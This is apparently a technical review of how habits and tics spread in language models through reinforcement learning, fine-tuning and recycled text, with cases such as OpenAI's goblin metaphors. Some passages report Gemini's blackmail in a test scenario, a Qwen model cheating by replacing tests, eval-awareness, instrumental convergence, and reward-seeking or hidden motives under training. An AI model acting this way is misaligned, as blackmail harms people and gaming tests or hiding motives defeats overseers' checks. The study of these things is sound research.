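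Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which imitates successful rollouts and discards the rest. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off and produced many more invalid shortcuts. They attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failures. If n of G rollouts succeed, and a feature appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures, GRPO makes the feature more or less common depending on the sign of k₊/n − k₋/(G − n). This is probably not the whole explanation, because one step of imitation on fresh successes would also reduce, on average, any feature that is rarer among successes than among failures. Such a feature is also rarer among successes than among all rollouts. Using the failures may help mainly by making the updates less noisy.

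### Preserving variety

An entropy bonus adds τH to the quantity that training maximises, where τ is the strength of the bonus. For a single two-way habit, the total is p·Δr + τH, which is highest when

L = Δr/τ

This is the same limit as under a KL penalty whose reference model shows the habit half the time. If Δr is 0.1 and τ is 0.04, the habit settles at 92 per cent, even if it started at 1 per cent. A KL penalty of the same strength would hold it at 11 per cent. The bonus also makes a rare habit more common when the reward is indifferent to it, and it does the same for rare mistakes. (A real bonus covers every choice the model makes, so it need not pull each habit towards exactly 50 per cent.)

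Cui and colleagues found simple entropy bonuses ineffective. According to *EntroPIC* (2025), such bonuses are sensitive to their settings, while methods that exclude some tokens from the update lose the learning signal from those tokens. Outside language models, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, by Zhang, Chang and Gao, shows that maximising entropy can cause policies to fail at control tasks that require precise actions.

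More selective methods alter the updates that reduce entropy most:

- Clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit, so unlikely tokens can gain more probability in one round. Like any clipping rule, it has no effect if the trainer takes only one step per collection of rollouts.
- Clip-Cov ignores a small random selection of the tokens whose probability and advantage are most strongly associated.
- KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the strongest association.

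verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives the results for two Qwen2.5 models. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average, 7B model | Average, 32B model | MATH-500, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 84.6 |

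Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Clip-higher improved the larger model's average but lowered its MATH-500 score by seven points. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which Clip-Cov brought an early improvement, but response length later collapsed.

A reward for variety can also encourage habits. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped entropy term to the advantage, which encourages longer chains of reasoning. Entropy tends to be high at words such as "first", "because" and "however", so a model trained this way might overuse them.

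High entropy also does not rule out a pervasive habit. A model that ends every answer with the same metaphor can still vary everything else. Zhao and colleagues preserved more variety in one specific habit, the format of solutions, when they raised the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01. The model still preferred TinyGSM's format but kept writing some solutions in ordinary language. Its single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts no longer fell.

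Variety in a model's answers may be easier to keep than to restore. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a model on 64 questions with a majority reward while slowly changing the strength of a term that encouraged exploration. In one set of runs, lowering the strength from 1.0 towards 0.2 made the model settle on a single answer to most of the questions. Undoing this collapse required raising the strength above the level at which it had occurred, by 0.21 in one run and 0.16 in the other.

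## From one setting and one model to the next

A reward applied to one kind of prompt can also change a model's responses to other kinds. A later model trained on those responses can pick up the change even if it never received the reward. OpenAI's goblin metaphors probably spread in both ways.

### How the goblins spread

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

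The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy was instructed to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", which means Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

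The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the rollouts with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it.

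OpenAI also describes a loop that runs through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Rewarded playful responses contain the creature words, the words become more common in rollouts, and some rollouts become SFT examples. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

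OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to keep them out of its responses.

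### What the report leaves out

OpenAI reports that the reward gap was positive 76.2 per cent of the time, but not how large it was. Without the size of the gap and the amount of variation in the other rewards, nobody can calculate g or check whether the words spread as fast as the softmax rule predicts. The case is also not clear evidence that a slight preference was enough, since the company says it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors.

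The audit also compared the model's responses that contained the words with others that did not. The reward may have favoured the words themselves or a playful style that often accompanied them. Rescoring the same responses with "goblin" replaced by a duller noun would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The absolute prevalence is also missing. A rise of 175 per cent could take a word from 1 in 10,000 responses to 2.75 in 10,000, or from 10 per cent of responses to 27.5 per cent. But the published shares set a rough upper limit. If no response mentioned goblins more than once, then at most 1.3 per cent of responses outside the Nerdy personality mentioned them, even if every Nerdy response did. The habit was probably not pervasive outside that personality, though it was conspicuous.

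The most serious gap is that OpenAI does not report a control in which the same model was trained without the Nerdy reward. Some other reward in the same run may have favoured creature words on all prompts, which would also have made mentions rise both with and without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5's training began before the discovery, so it may have received the same reward as well as the SFT examples. Its goblins are therefore not clear evidence of inheritance.

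Figures from the released models make the transfer look weaker. In a chart in the report, OpenAI compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 by personality. As PC Gamer reads it, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881 per cent for Nerdy, 737 per cent for Quirky, 265 per cent for Friendly and 64 per cent for the default personality, and fell for Efficient and Professional. If the word was still rare, its log-odds rose by about 3.7 for Nerdy and 0.5 for the default, which is far from equal relative growth. Both findings can be right, because one follows a training run and the other compares two products that differ in many ways. But the near-equal rise in training should not be taken as a measure of how far the habit spread among ordinary users.

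One outside test failed to reproduce the habit in GPT-5.5. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, took ten samples per prompt from each of five GPT models. GPT-5.5 never answered with a goblin when asked for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word that begins with g and ends with n, or topics in a conversation about fantasy. The post presents this as evidence against the theory that the goblins came from training on human preferences. It is weak evidence, because a habit that appears in 1 per cent of answers would be absent from ten samples about 90 per cent of the time, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" as its favourite word in eight answers out of ten, but that has little to do with how often it called a software bug a goblin.

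### Spread across prompts

Habits spread across prompts through the model's shared parameters, and K(x, x′) measures how much an update on prompt x′ raises the habit's log-odds on prompt x. When a word is rare, multiplying its frequency by a given factor adds the same amount to its log-odds, whatever its starting frequency. Equal relative growth on Nerdy and ordinary prompts therefore implies that an update from a Nerdy prompt raised the log-odds of "goblin" by about the same amount on both.

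This can be true even if goblins remain heavily concentrated in one personality. Suppose the word appears in 4 per cent of Nerdy responses and 0.05 per cent of the rest, and training makes it five times as common everywhere. The figures become 20 per cent and 0.25 per cent, so the word is still 80 times as common under Nerdy. But if Nerdy accounts for only 2.5 per cent of responses, about a third of the increase comes from the other responses.

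Applying a reward in only one condition does not confine its effects to that condition, because the reward neither encourages nor discourages the habit elsewhere. To confine the habit to one condition, training has to discourage it in the others, for example with a reward that disfavours it on ordinary prompts or a KL penalty on those prompts.

Transfer can reach settings quite unlike the training tasks. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, on games in which a player faces a copy of itself. Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes, so it recommends betraying the copy in a single game of this kind. After training, Kimi was more sympathetic to the theory even in abstract discussion. This was an initial demonstration, and the researchers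 say the size of the effect in more realistic training still needs measuring.

Studies of skills suggest that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. But improvement on open-ended prompts required a reward model, and was larger when the training prompts were more open-ended. For a single habit, K is the same in both directions, but transfer also depends on g·p(1 − p) at the source. Training on a personality in which the habit is fairly common and well rewarded can therefore change behavior on ordinary prompts far more than training on ordinary prompts changes the personality.

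To become common in a new setting, a habit must also appear there occasionally to begin with. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could extend a reasoning skill to a new context if at least about 1 per cent of pretraining had covered that context, but not if pretraining had left it out. A habit's starting frequency matters in a similar way. If a habit becomes five times as common, people notice a rise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent but not a rise from one in a million to five in a million.

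### Inheritance through fine-tuning data

SFT can pass on a habit without any reward for it. If a model shows a habit in 20 per cent of its responses and a developer trains the next model on them, SFT pulls the new model towards 20 per cent. The first model may have needed thousands of reinforcement learning updates to reach that rate. The second starts reinforcement learning near it, past the slow early stage of the softmax rule, and if its reward also favours the habit, the rate rises further. This resembles resetting the reference model, since each round begins where the previous one ended.

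In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team investigated which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-relevant properties. They applied Gemini's SFT data to a model that had only been pretrained. Most of the properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this, and they do not extend the claim to other model families.

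The finding does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the responses in an SFT dataset often come from an earlier model that may have acquired the habit through a reward. In their next study, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, the Google DeepMind researchers note that a behaviour becomes easier to pass on once a teacher model has it, for example from reinforcement learning.

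That study examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Date confusion: when asked to summarise documents from 2026, the model doubts that it really is 2026.
- Blackmail: in a contrived test scenario, the model resorts to blackmail.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

To find where the traits came from, Google DeepMind trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on four datasets. All four used the same 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the traits, but the responses came from different sources. One dataset kept Olmo's original responses, which other open models had written. The other three used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

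Date confusion and blackmail persisted only when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses. Students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher, though not by the same amount. Students were less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model had written the responses.

### Why filtering often fails

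The obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show the trait. Google DeepMind tested this on small groups of prompts that seemed likely to matter. For date confusion, it used the 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either model role-played.

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
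| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Almost as strong as before |

The selected responses were enough to cause the trait, and replacing them removed it. Deleting them did almost nothing.

A simplified calculation suggests why replacement works better than deletion. Suppose the rest of the data raises the log-odds of date confusion by a small amount m at each step, because it comes from a teacher with the same general manner. If the trainer drops the date prompts, nothing counters this increase. If the trainer keeps them and pairs them with responses that lack the trait, they lower the log-odds by d·p at each step, where d is their share of the data and p is the trait's prevalence. The two effects balance at p = m/d. With m = 0.005 and 734 date prompts out of 10,000, the trait settles at about 7 per cent.

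The calculation takes m as given, and the researchers disagree with no one so much as with the data about where it comes from. They began with seven hypotheses, and the experiments count against several of them:

- Mild examples may slip past the filter and generalise to stronger forms of the trait. The results are consistent with this.
- In subliminal learning, a student picks up traits from a teacher's responses even when the responses have nothing to do with them. This requires both models to start from the same initial parameters. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, so it is an unlikely explanation here.
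- The model may infer what sort of assistant would have written the data and adopt the rest of that character. It could know the character from pretraining or piece it together during SFT. A single "Gemini" character does not fit the results well, because the three traits behaved so differently.
- The prompts may be responsible, either because they don't cover the situation in which the trait appears or because certain prompts cause odd generalisation whatever the response. For date confusion and blackmail, changing only the responses made the difference.
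- Pretraining may have fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data could change it. The same experiment counts against this for those two traits.

Google DeepMind cannot yet say whether mild examples or an inferred character matters more in passing habits from one model to another. When the team replaced Olmo's responses with Gemini's at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as it would if many examples each contributed a little. Blackmail needed fewer Gemini examples, and increased when the team used Gemini's responses on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset that either model had refused. The team tentatively suggests that Gemini passes on a readiness to play roles, which then leads to blackmail.

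OpenAI's creature-word filter faces the same difficulty. A program can find every "goblin" in a dataset, but the remaining examples may still have the playful style that makes a model likely to mention goblins. Deleting the goblin examples also removes prompts on which a model could have learned to choose a different metaphor, while rewriting the responses would keep those prompts. However, none of the DeepMind experiments involved a verbal tic, and a single word may be easier to remove than a tendency to doubt the date.

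### Habits from one release to the next

The tics of old models don't necessarily accumulate in new ones. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, writes that each tic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, becomes famous among users, attracts bug reports and then disappears with the next model. The best known, from July 2025, is "You're absolutely right!", which Claude Code said after a user answered "Yes please" to its question about whether to delete some code.

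Word counts suggest that the best-known habits of AI writing fade while less familiar ones remain or grow. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, compared recent models' writing with human writing and identified more than 7,000 overused features. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 88 per cent fewer em dashes than people did before ChatGPT and 29 per cent fewer of the well-known signs of AI writing. But explanations of what something is not appeared 12 times as often in its writing as in people's. Claude made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people do, and Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often.

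Part of this contrast may arise because people compiled the lists of well-known signs from older models' writing. Any new model with a different style would score better on them, even if its developer had done nothing about tics. A measure that covers the whole vocabulary avoids this problem. According to the October update of Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), Claude's word choice has been moving closer to human writing by that measure, while GPT's has been moving further away.

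New habits also appear. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) describes models that swear mostly to themselves and mostly when stuck on a task. This habit, at least, has therefore not spread evenly across settings.

None of these counts identifies a cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines the overuse of "not X but Y", considers training on human preferences the most likely source but calls this an inference, because it didn't compare models before and after that training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They also point out that a developer can change a model without changing its name. In September, Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version less prone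 to repeating itself and kept the name. Anyone who tracks a habit across releases therefore needs to record the date of every sample.

### When a bias passes from learner to learner

Cognitive scientists had a theory of this kind of inheritance, called iterated learning, before large language models existed. In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. How a weak bias changes over many rounds depends on how the learners choose a rule.

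In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed Bayesian learners. Such a learner has a prior, which says how plausible each rule seems before any examples arrive, and combines it with the evidence. If each learner then picks a rule at random, in proportion to its probability given the evidence, the chain of learners converges to the prior. To see why the prior is stable, suppose one learner's rule h has the distribution P(h). The examples d then have the distribution P(d), and the next learner's rule h′ has the distribution

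Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

where the sum runs over all possible sets of examples. A bias of 51 per cent towards a rule stays at 51 per cent.

Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths showed in the same year that learners who always pick the most likely rule can behave very differently. Suppose rule A produces one form of a word 90 per cent of the time and another form the rest of the time, while rule B does the reverse. Each learner hears two examples and has a slight bias towards A. The learner picks the rule that favours the form it heard if both examples match, but picks A if they differ, because the evidence then favours neither rule and only the bias is left.

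A learner taught by a B user switches to A unless both examples show B's usual form, so the probability of switching is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A learner taught by an A user switches to B only if both examples show A's unusual form, which has a probability of 0.1² = 0.01. In the long run, the share of learners using A is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.01), or 95 per cent.

The strength of the bias does not affect this result. Priors of 51 and 80 per cent both give A a 95 per cent share, because either is enough to break a tie. The amount of evidence matters a great deal, though. If each learner hears only one example, there are no ties to break, and A's share is 50 per cent under either prior.

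Language models do not fit fully into either group. SFT produces a single set of parameters, much as the second kind of learner picks a single rule, but those parameters describe a whole distribution of responses. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a sufficiently flexible model trained to predict the next token recovers the frequencies in its training text. The model passes those frequencies on if it writes by sampling, but if it always writes the most probable token, it will always make a choice that it would have made 51 per cent of the time under sampling.

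Most systems fall between these extremes, because developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes probable tokens more probable. For a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. If each model learns the choice perfectly from the previous model's output, a token with a probability of 60 per cent rises to 98 per cent in ten rounds, while one at 1 per cent falls to 0.3 per cent after a single round. Low temperatures therefore cannot explain how a rare word such as "goblin" becomes common, although they could make it nearly universal once it is the usual choice.

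### Words as gene variants

In 2010 Florencia Reali and Griffiths connected iterated learning directly to population genetics. Suppose a learner hears N uses of a word that has two variants, x of them the first variant. With a symmetric prior of strength a, the learner's estimate of the first variant's frequency is

(x + a/2) / (N + a)

If the learner then produces N new uses at that frequency, the count follows the Wright–Fisher model with mutation, in which each copy changes into the other variant with probability a/(2(N + a)). With N = 100 and a = 1, this probability is about 0.5 per cent per generation. The learner's prior acts like mutation because it keeps a little probability on a variant missing from the examples.

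Reali and Griffiths used this as a neutral model, a baseline for language change in which no variant has an advantage. It could reproduce the S-shaped curve seen when new forms replace old ones. So an S-shaped rise in a habit over several model releases does not by itself show that a reward favoured it.

Selection happens when somebody chooses which outputs the next model will learn from. Damien Ferbach and colleagues studied this in 2024 in generative models retrained on curated samples. In each round, the model produces several candidates, and a person or a reward model picks one with a probability that depends on their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The chosen samples become the next training set. They proved that repeated retraining drives the average reward towards its maximum, even though the training data contains no rewards or rejected samples.

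With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a habit by exp(Δr), where Δr is the reward gap, so the log-odds rise by Δr. Retraining on curated outputs therefore follows the replicator equation, with each round as one generation. If Δr is 0.1, a habit that starts at 1 per cent passes 50 per cent after 46 rounds. With only two candidates, the log-odds of a rare habit rise by about 0.05 per round, roughly half as fast.

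Ferbach and colleagues also studied training sets that always include some real data. The real data pulls habits back toward their original frequencies, as mutation can in a population, and a small change in the share of real data can matter a lot. In the example above, with many candidates, the habit would stop growing at about 48 per cent if original data replaced 5 per cent of each training set, and at about 8 per cent if it replaced 10 per cent.

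### Drift and selection in recycled text

The same process can happen through the public web, where no single developer controls it. Riis models a text of M words. In each round, a random share α of the words is deleted, and a model trained on the current text writes replacements at the current frequencies. For a word with frequency p, deletion adds α(1 − α)p(1 − p)/M to the variance of its frequency and replacement adds αp(1 − p)/M, for a total of α(2 − α)p(1 − p)/M.

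Riis gives the effective population size as

Ne = M / [2α(2 − α)]

This formula uses the convention for organisms that carry two copies of each gene. In the single-copy convention used earlier for policies, Ne is twice as large, at M/[α(2 − α)]. Ne equals M when models rewrite the whole text in every round and about 5.3M when they rewrite a tenth of it. Replacing less text per round slows drift, but a word's chance of eventually taking over still equals its starting frequency.

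To see what drift removes, Riis took Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, about four million words, and trained a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The model then rewrote the text, and Riis repeated the process on the new version. After 12 rounds of complete replacement, 47 per cent of the distinct words survived, but only 21 per cent of the distinct three-word sequences did. When the model replaced a quarter of the text in each round, the figures were 86 and 72 per cent.

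Drift on this scale eliminates rare forms but barely changes the frequency of common ones. In a four-million-word text, drift changes the share of a word that makes up 1 per cent of the total by about 0.005 percentage points per round. A bias that raised the word's log-odds by just 0.01 would add about twice that in the first round and continue to raise its share in later rounds. The public record of text is vastly larger, so even very weak biases in how people and programs select what to publish should outweigh chance for any word in regular use.

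A sampling setting can act as selection too. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned an image model on its own pictures. They restarted from the original model each time, so only the pictures could carry defects from one round to the next. Restarting seemed to limit the spread of formats in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with expert iteration, but here image quality still deteriorated badly within a few rounds in every setup. The most important setting was the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. High values produced garish, repetitive images, and low values produced blur.

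Yoon and colleagues explain this with the mathematics of animal breeding. If a breeder keeps only the animals at one end of a trait's range in each generation, the trait's average moves at a steady rate while its variance levels off. They found that fine detail in the images followed this pattern, with the guidance scale corresponding to the breeder's selection. When real images made up 90 per cent of each training set, the decline slowed but did not stop, so a little original data may be less effective in practice than in the idealised calculation.

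People also carry models' habits into new training data. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release, compared with an estimate of their use had it not been released. In an experiment with 496 participants, a short conversation with a chatbot led people to adopt some of its words. A developer who removed all machine-written text from a dataset would still keep these words, because people had said them.

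## Predicting and stopping the spread of a habit

Before a reinforcement learning run starts, a developer can measure how common each habit is and how strongly the reward favours it. If those two measurements predict which habits will spread, the developer can change the reward or the starting model before weeks of training.

### Reflection AI's forecasts for Beam

Reflection AI tried to predict how habits would spread in the part of Beam's training that targeted safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. From a few dozen scored groups of rollouts, it estimated each habit's prevalence p and reward gap g, measured in within-group standard deviations. It fitted the learning constant κη on one completed run and reused it for the others. The softmax rule then predicts whether each habit will grow or shrink, and how fast.

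The main numerical result is about reward rather than habits. Beam's reward had several components, and the company predicted how much each would rise using

dR/dt = κη·σ_R

where R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The equation follows from the Price equation if each response's probability grows in proportion to its advantage. Average reward then rises in proportion to the covariance of advantage and reward, which equals σ_R because the advantage is the reward measured in units of σ_R. Reward keeps rising as long as responses to the same prompt earn different scores.

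Across 318 training runs, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the gains that followed, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling alone, which is the score a model would reach if it always gave the best of k attempts. These correlations correspond to 62 and 21 per cent of the variation in the gains. This is strong evidence that early measurements can show which parts of the reward will improve most. It is weaker evidence about how much they will improve, because doubling every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged. The evidence is also limited because all the runs came from one company, and many probably shared prompts and graders.

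The result also does not test whether rare habits start slowly, because the equation for the 318 runs lacks the factor that would slow them. If a share p of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the softmax rule multiplies the right-hand side by 2p(1 − p), which makes growth about 50 times slower when p is 1 per cent.

Reflection AI made separate forecasts for misbehaviours that its graders could detect. It reports that the softmax rule correctly predicted whether these misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but it gives no accuracy figure. Guessing gets the direction right half the time, so five guesses would all be correct once in 32 tries. Some forecasts also concerned rewards that the company had changed to discourage the misbehaviour, where almost any theory would predict a decline. The forecasts were still useful for guiding filters and reward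 changes against formulaic templates and unnecessary formatting.

A few dozen groups are too few to detect a small g for a rare habit. Forty groups of 16 rollouts would include about 64 examples of a habit at 10 per cent prevalence, which gives g a standard error of about 0.13. At 1 per cent prevalence, they would include only about six examples, and the standard error would be 0.4, too large to distinguish a g of 0.2 from zero.

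The gap g may also change during training. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks. While the model was weak, raters' overall preferences depended most on how fully a response covered the request. As the model improved, their preferences depended more on whether the response stayed focused. A habit of adding extra detail could therefore begin with a positive g and end with a negative one.

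Measuring a model's entropy before GRPO can also help predict the results. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared versions of a small coding model after different amounts of SFT. The version that scored highest before GRPO gave the worst results afterwards, while versions with higher entropy did better. This fits the reward equation, since a model that gives nearly the same answer each time has little variation in its rewards.

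Researchers can use the dataset alone to forecast the effects of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* used differences in a model's internal activity on such pairs to predict how its values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But most of the change came from the model refusing less often, so the method may have detected little else. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, says the company Goodfire has also built a tool that predicts which behaviours this kind of training will strengthen or suppress.

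### Whether SFT or reinforcement learning sets a model's habits

Google DeepMind compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, on harmful and harmless requests, and on a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. They also responded similarly to 50,000 user prompts, although the team thinks many of the behaviours its automatic raters flagged there were false alarms, which would make any two models look more alike.

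Reflection AI agrees that the SFT checkpoint is informative, but found that a habit's prevalence can change greatly afterwards. It cites *Steering RL Training*, in which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests. The model cheated, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of responses before training, and cheated in about 79 per cent after 200 steps.

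Both findings can be right if the reward was nearly the same with or without the behaviours that Google DeepMind measured. When g is zero, the softmax rule leaves prevalence at its level after SFT. For prevalence to stay close to that level, g would generally have to be very small. In a run that takes a habit with g = 0.5 from 10 to 95 per cent, a habit with g = 0.05 would go from 10 to 14.2 per cent, and one with g = 0.01 would reach 10.7 per cent. A habit that starts very close to 0 or 100 per cent could also stay there with a larger g.

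Some habits can change a lot during a training run while others barely change. *LEGO-RL* (2026) counted a coding agent's habits in 420 attempts from the start of one run and 420 from the end. The last column converts the counts to log-odds.

| Behaviour | Start of run | End of run | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file it edited | 73.6% | 98.1% | +2.9 |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% | +0.9 |
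| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% | +0.6 |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% | +0.1 |

Researchers could test the explanation by measuring g for each behaviour at Gemini's SFT checkpoint. The explanation would be weakened if a behaviour with a clearly positive g and a moderate prevalence did not change during a long run. It would also be weakened if a behaviour with a g of zero throughout training became more common in every repeated run, or less common in every one.

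A good candidate for this test is a model's habit of remarking that it may be in an evaluation. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) found that SFT increased these remarks, preference training nearly eliminated them and reinforcement learning increased them again. Olmo 3.1, which differs from Olmo 3 only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, made them roughly twice as often. Google DeepMind found little difference in awareness of being tested between the SFT and production versions of Gemini. If the indifferent-reward explanation is correct, the remarks should have a positive g in Olmo's rollouts, perhaps because they accompany careful reasoning, and a g near zero in Gemini's.

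Habits with g near zero, which Reflection AI describes as "frozen", can still drift. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that behaviours left out of the training objective can differ from one retraining to the next. Such a habit may therefore stay at its SFT level on average but drift from it in individual runs.

A constant g also cannot explain a habit that rises and then falls, because under the softmax rule it can only move a habit in one direction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as power or self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. This behaviour increased early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 22.4 per cent at step 800, 17.1 per cent at step 1,375 and 11.8 per cent in the final model, below its level after SFT. These percentages correspond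 to 17, 13 and 9 tasks, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked quirks that Tülu 3, another open model, had learned from SFT data. Later training strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. The researchers found no simple way to predict which would grow. They suggest looking at which features the preference data favours. Doing so would be a step towards measuring g.

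### Selection among motives

The same reasoning may apply to a model's motives. The behavioral selection model, a framework from AI safety research, treats a motive as a pattern inside an AI model that influences its actions. A motive gains influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. Its final influence also depends on how likely the AI model was to develop it in the first place.

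A coding model could earn the highest possible reward for several reasons. It might seek reward for its own sake. It might have some long-term goal and seek reward so that training preserves its influence. Or it might have several narrower drives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, that together produce the same behaviour.

If these motives lead to the same responses, training on behaviour gives none of them an advantage, because the reward gap between them is zero. Under the replicator equation, their relative frequencies would stay the same, while the softmax rule would favour whichever was most common at the start. The difference between the motives would matter after training, when they could lead to different actions.

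The basic framework assumes that reward alone determines which motives gain influence and that the model understands the consequences of its actions. In practice, developers also test models and retrain those that misbehave, which could remove visible bad motives but favour hidden ones. The order of events may also matter. If training penalises a crude form of cheating early, the model may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward.

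A toy model turns part of this framework into equations. Suppose a share p of rollouts involve reasoning about how to get reward. These earn R₁ on average and the others earn R₀, so the expected reward is

p·R₁ + (1 − p)·R₀

The log-odds of reward-seeking rises at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀), where p is the probability of reward-seeking and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without it. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task without reward-seeking, which raises R₀ and narrows the gap between R₁ and R₀. If p is 0.1 per cent, R₁ is 0.9 and R₀ is 0.5, the log-odds of success without reward-seeking at first rises about 600 times as fast as the log-odds of reward-seeking. In that case, reward-seeking will probably lose its advantage before it becomes common.

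Training on many kinds of task can change whether reward-seeking or ordinary skill wins. If reward-seeking transfers fully between tasks and ordinary skill does not transfer at all, about 600 kinds of task would make their initial speeds equal. In simulations of the toy model, reward-seeking needed more kinds of task to win when it started out rarer.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. Skills such as arithmetic also transfer well, and reward-seeking may depend on them, since knowing what a grader rewards does not help a model that cannot produce it. The toy model also ignores any disadvantage of thinking about the grader. Its scaling laws come from simulated equations, so the obvious next step is to measure the same quantities in small language models.

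### The cost of acting late

Suppose a habit begins at 1 per cent prevalence and the reward favours it steadily, with c = 2κηg = 0.04 under the softmax rule. The habit takes about 2,080 updates to reach 5 per cent and only 1,240 more to reach 95 per cent. A developer who checked after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 updates would find it in 1.6, 4.3 and 89 per cent of responses. The developer would need about 2,500 responses from each of the first checkpoint and the starting model to distinguish 1.6 per cent from the original 1 per cent.

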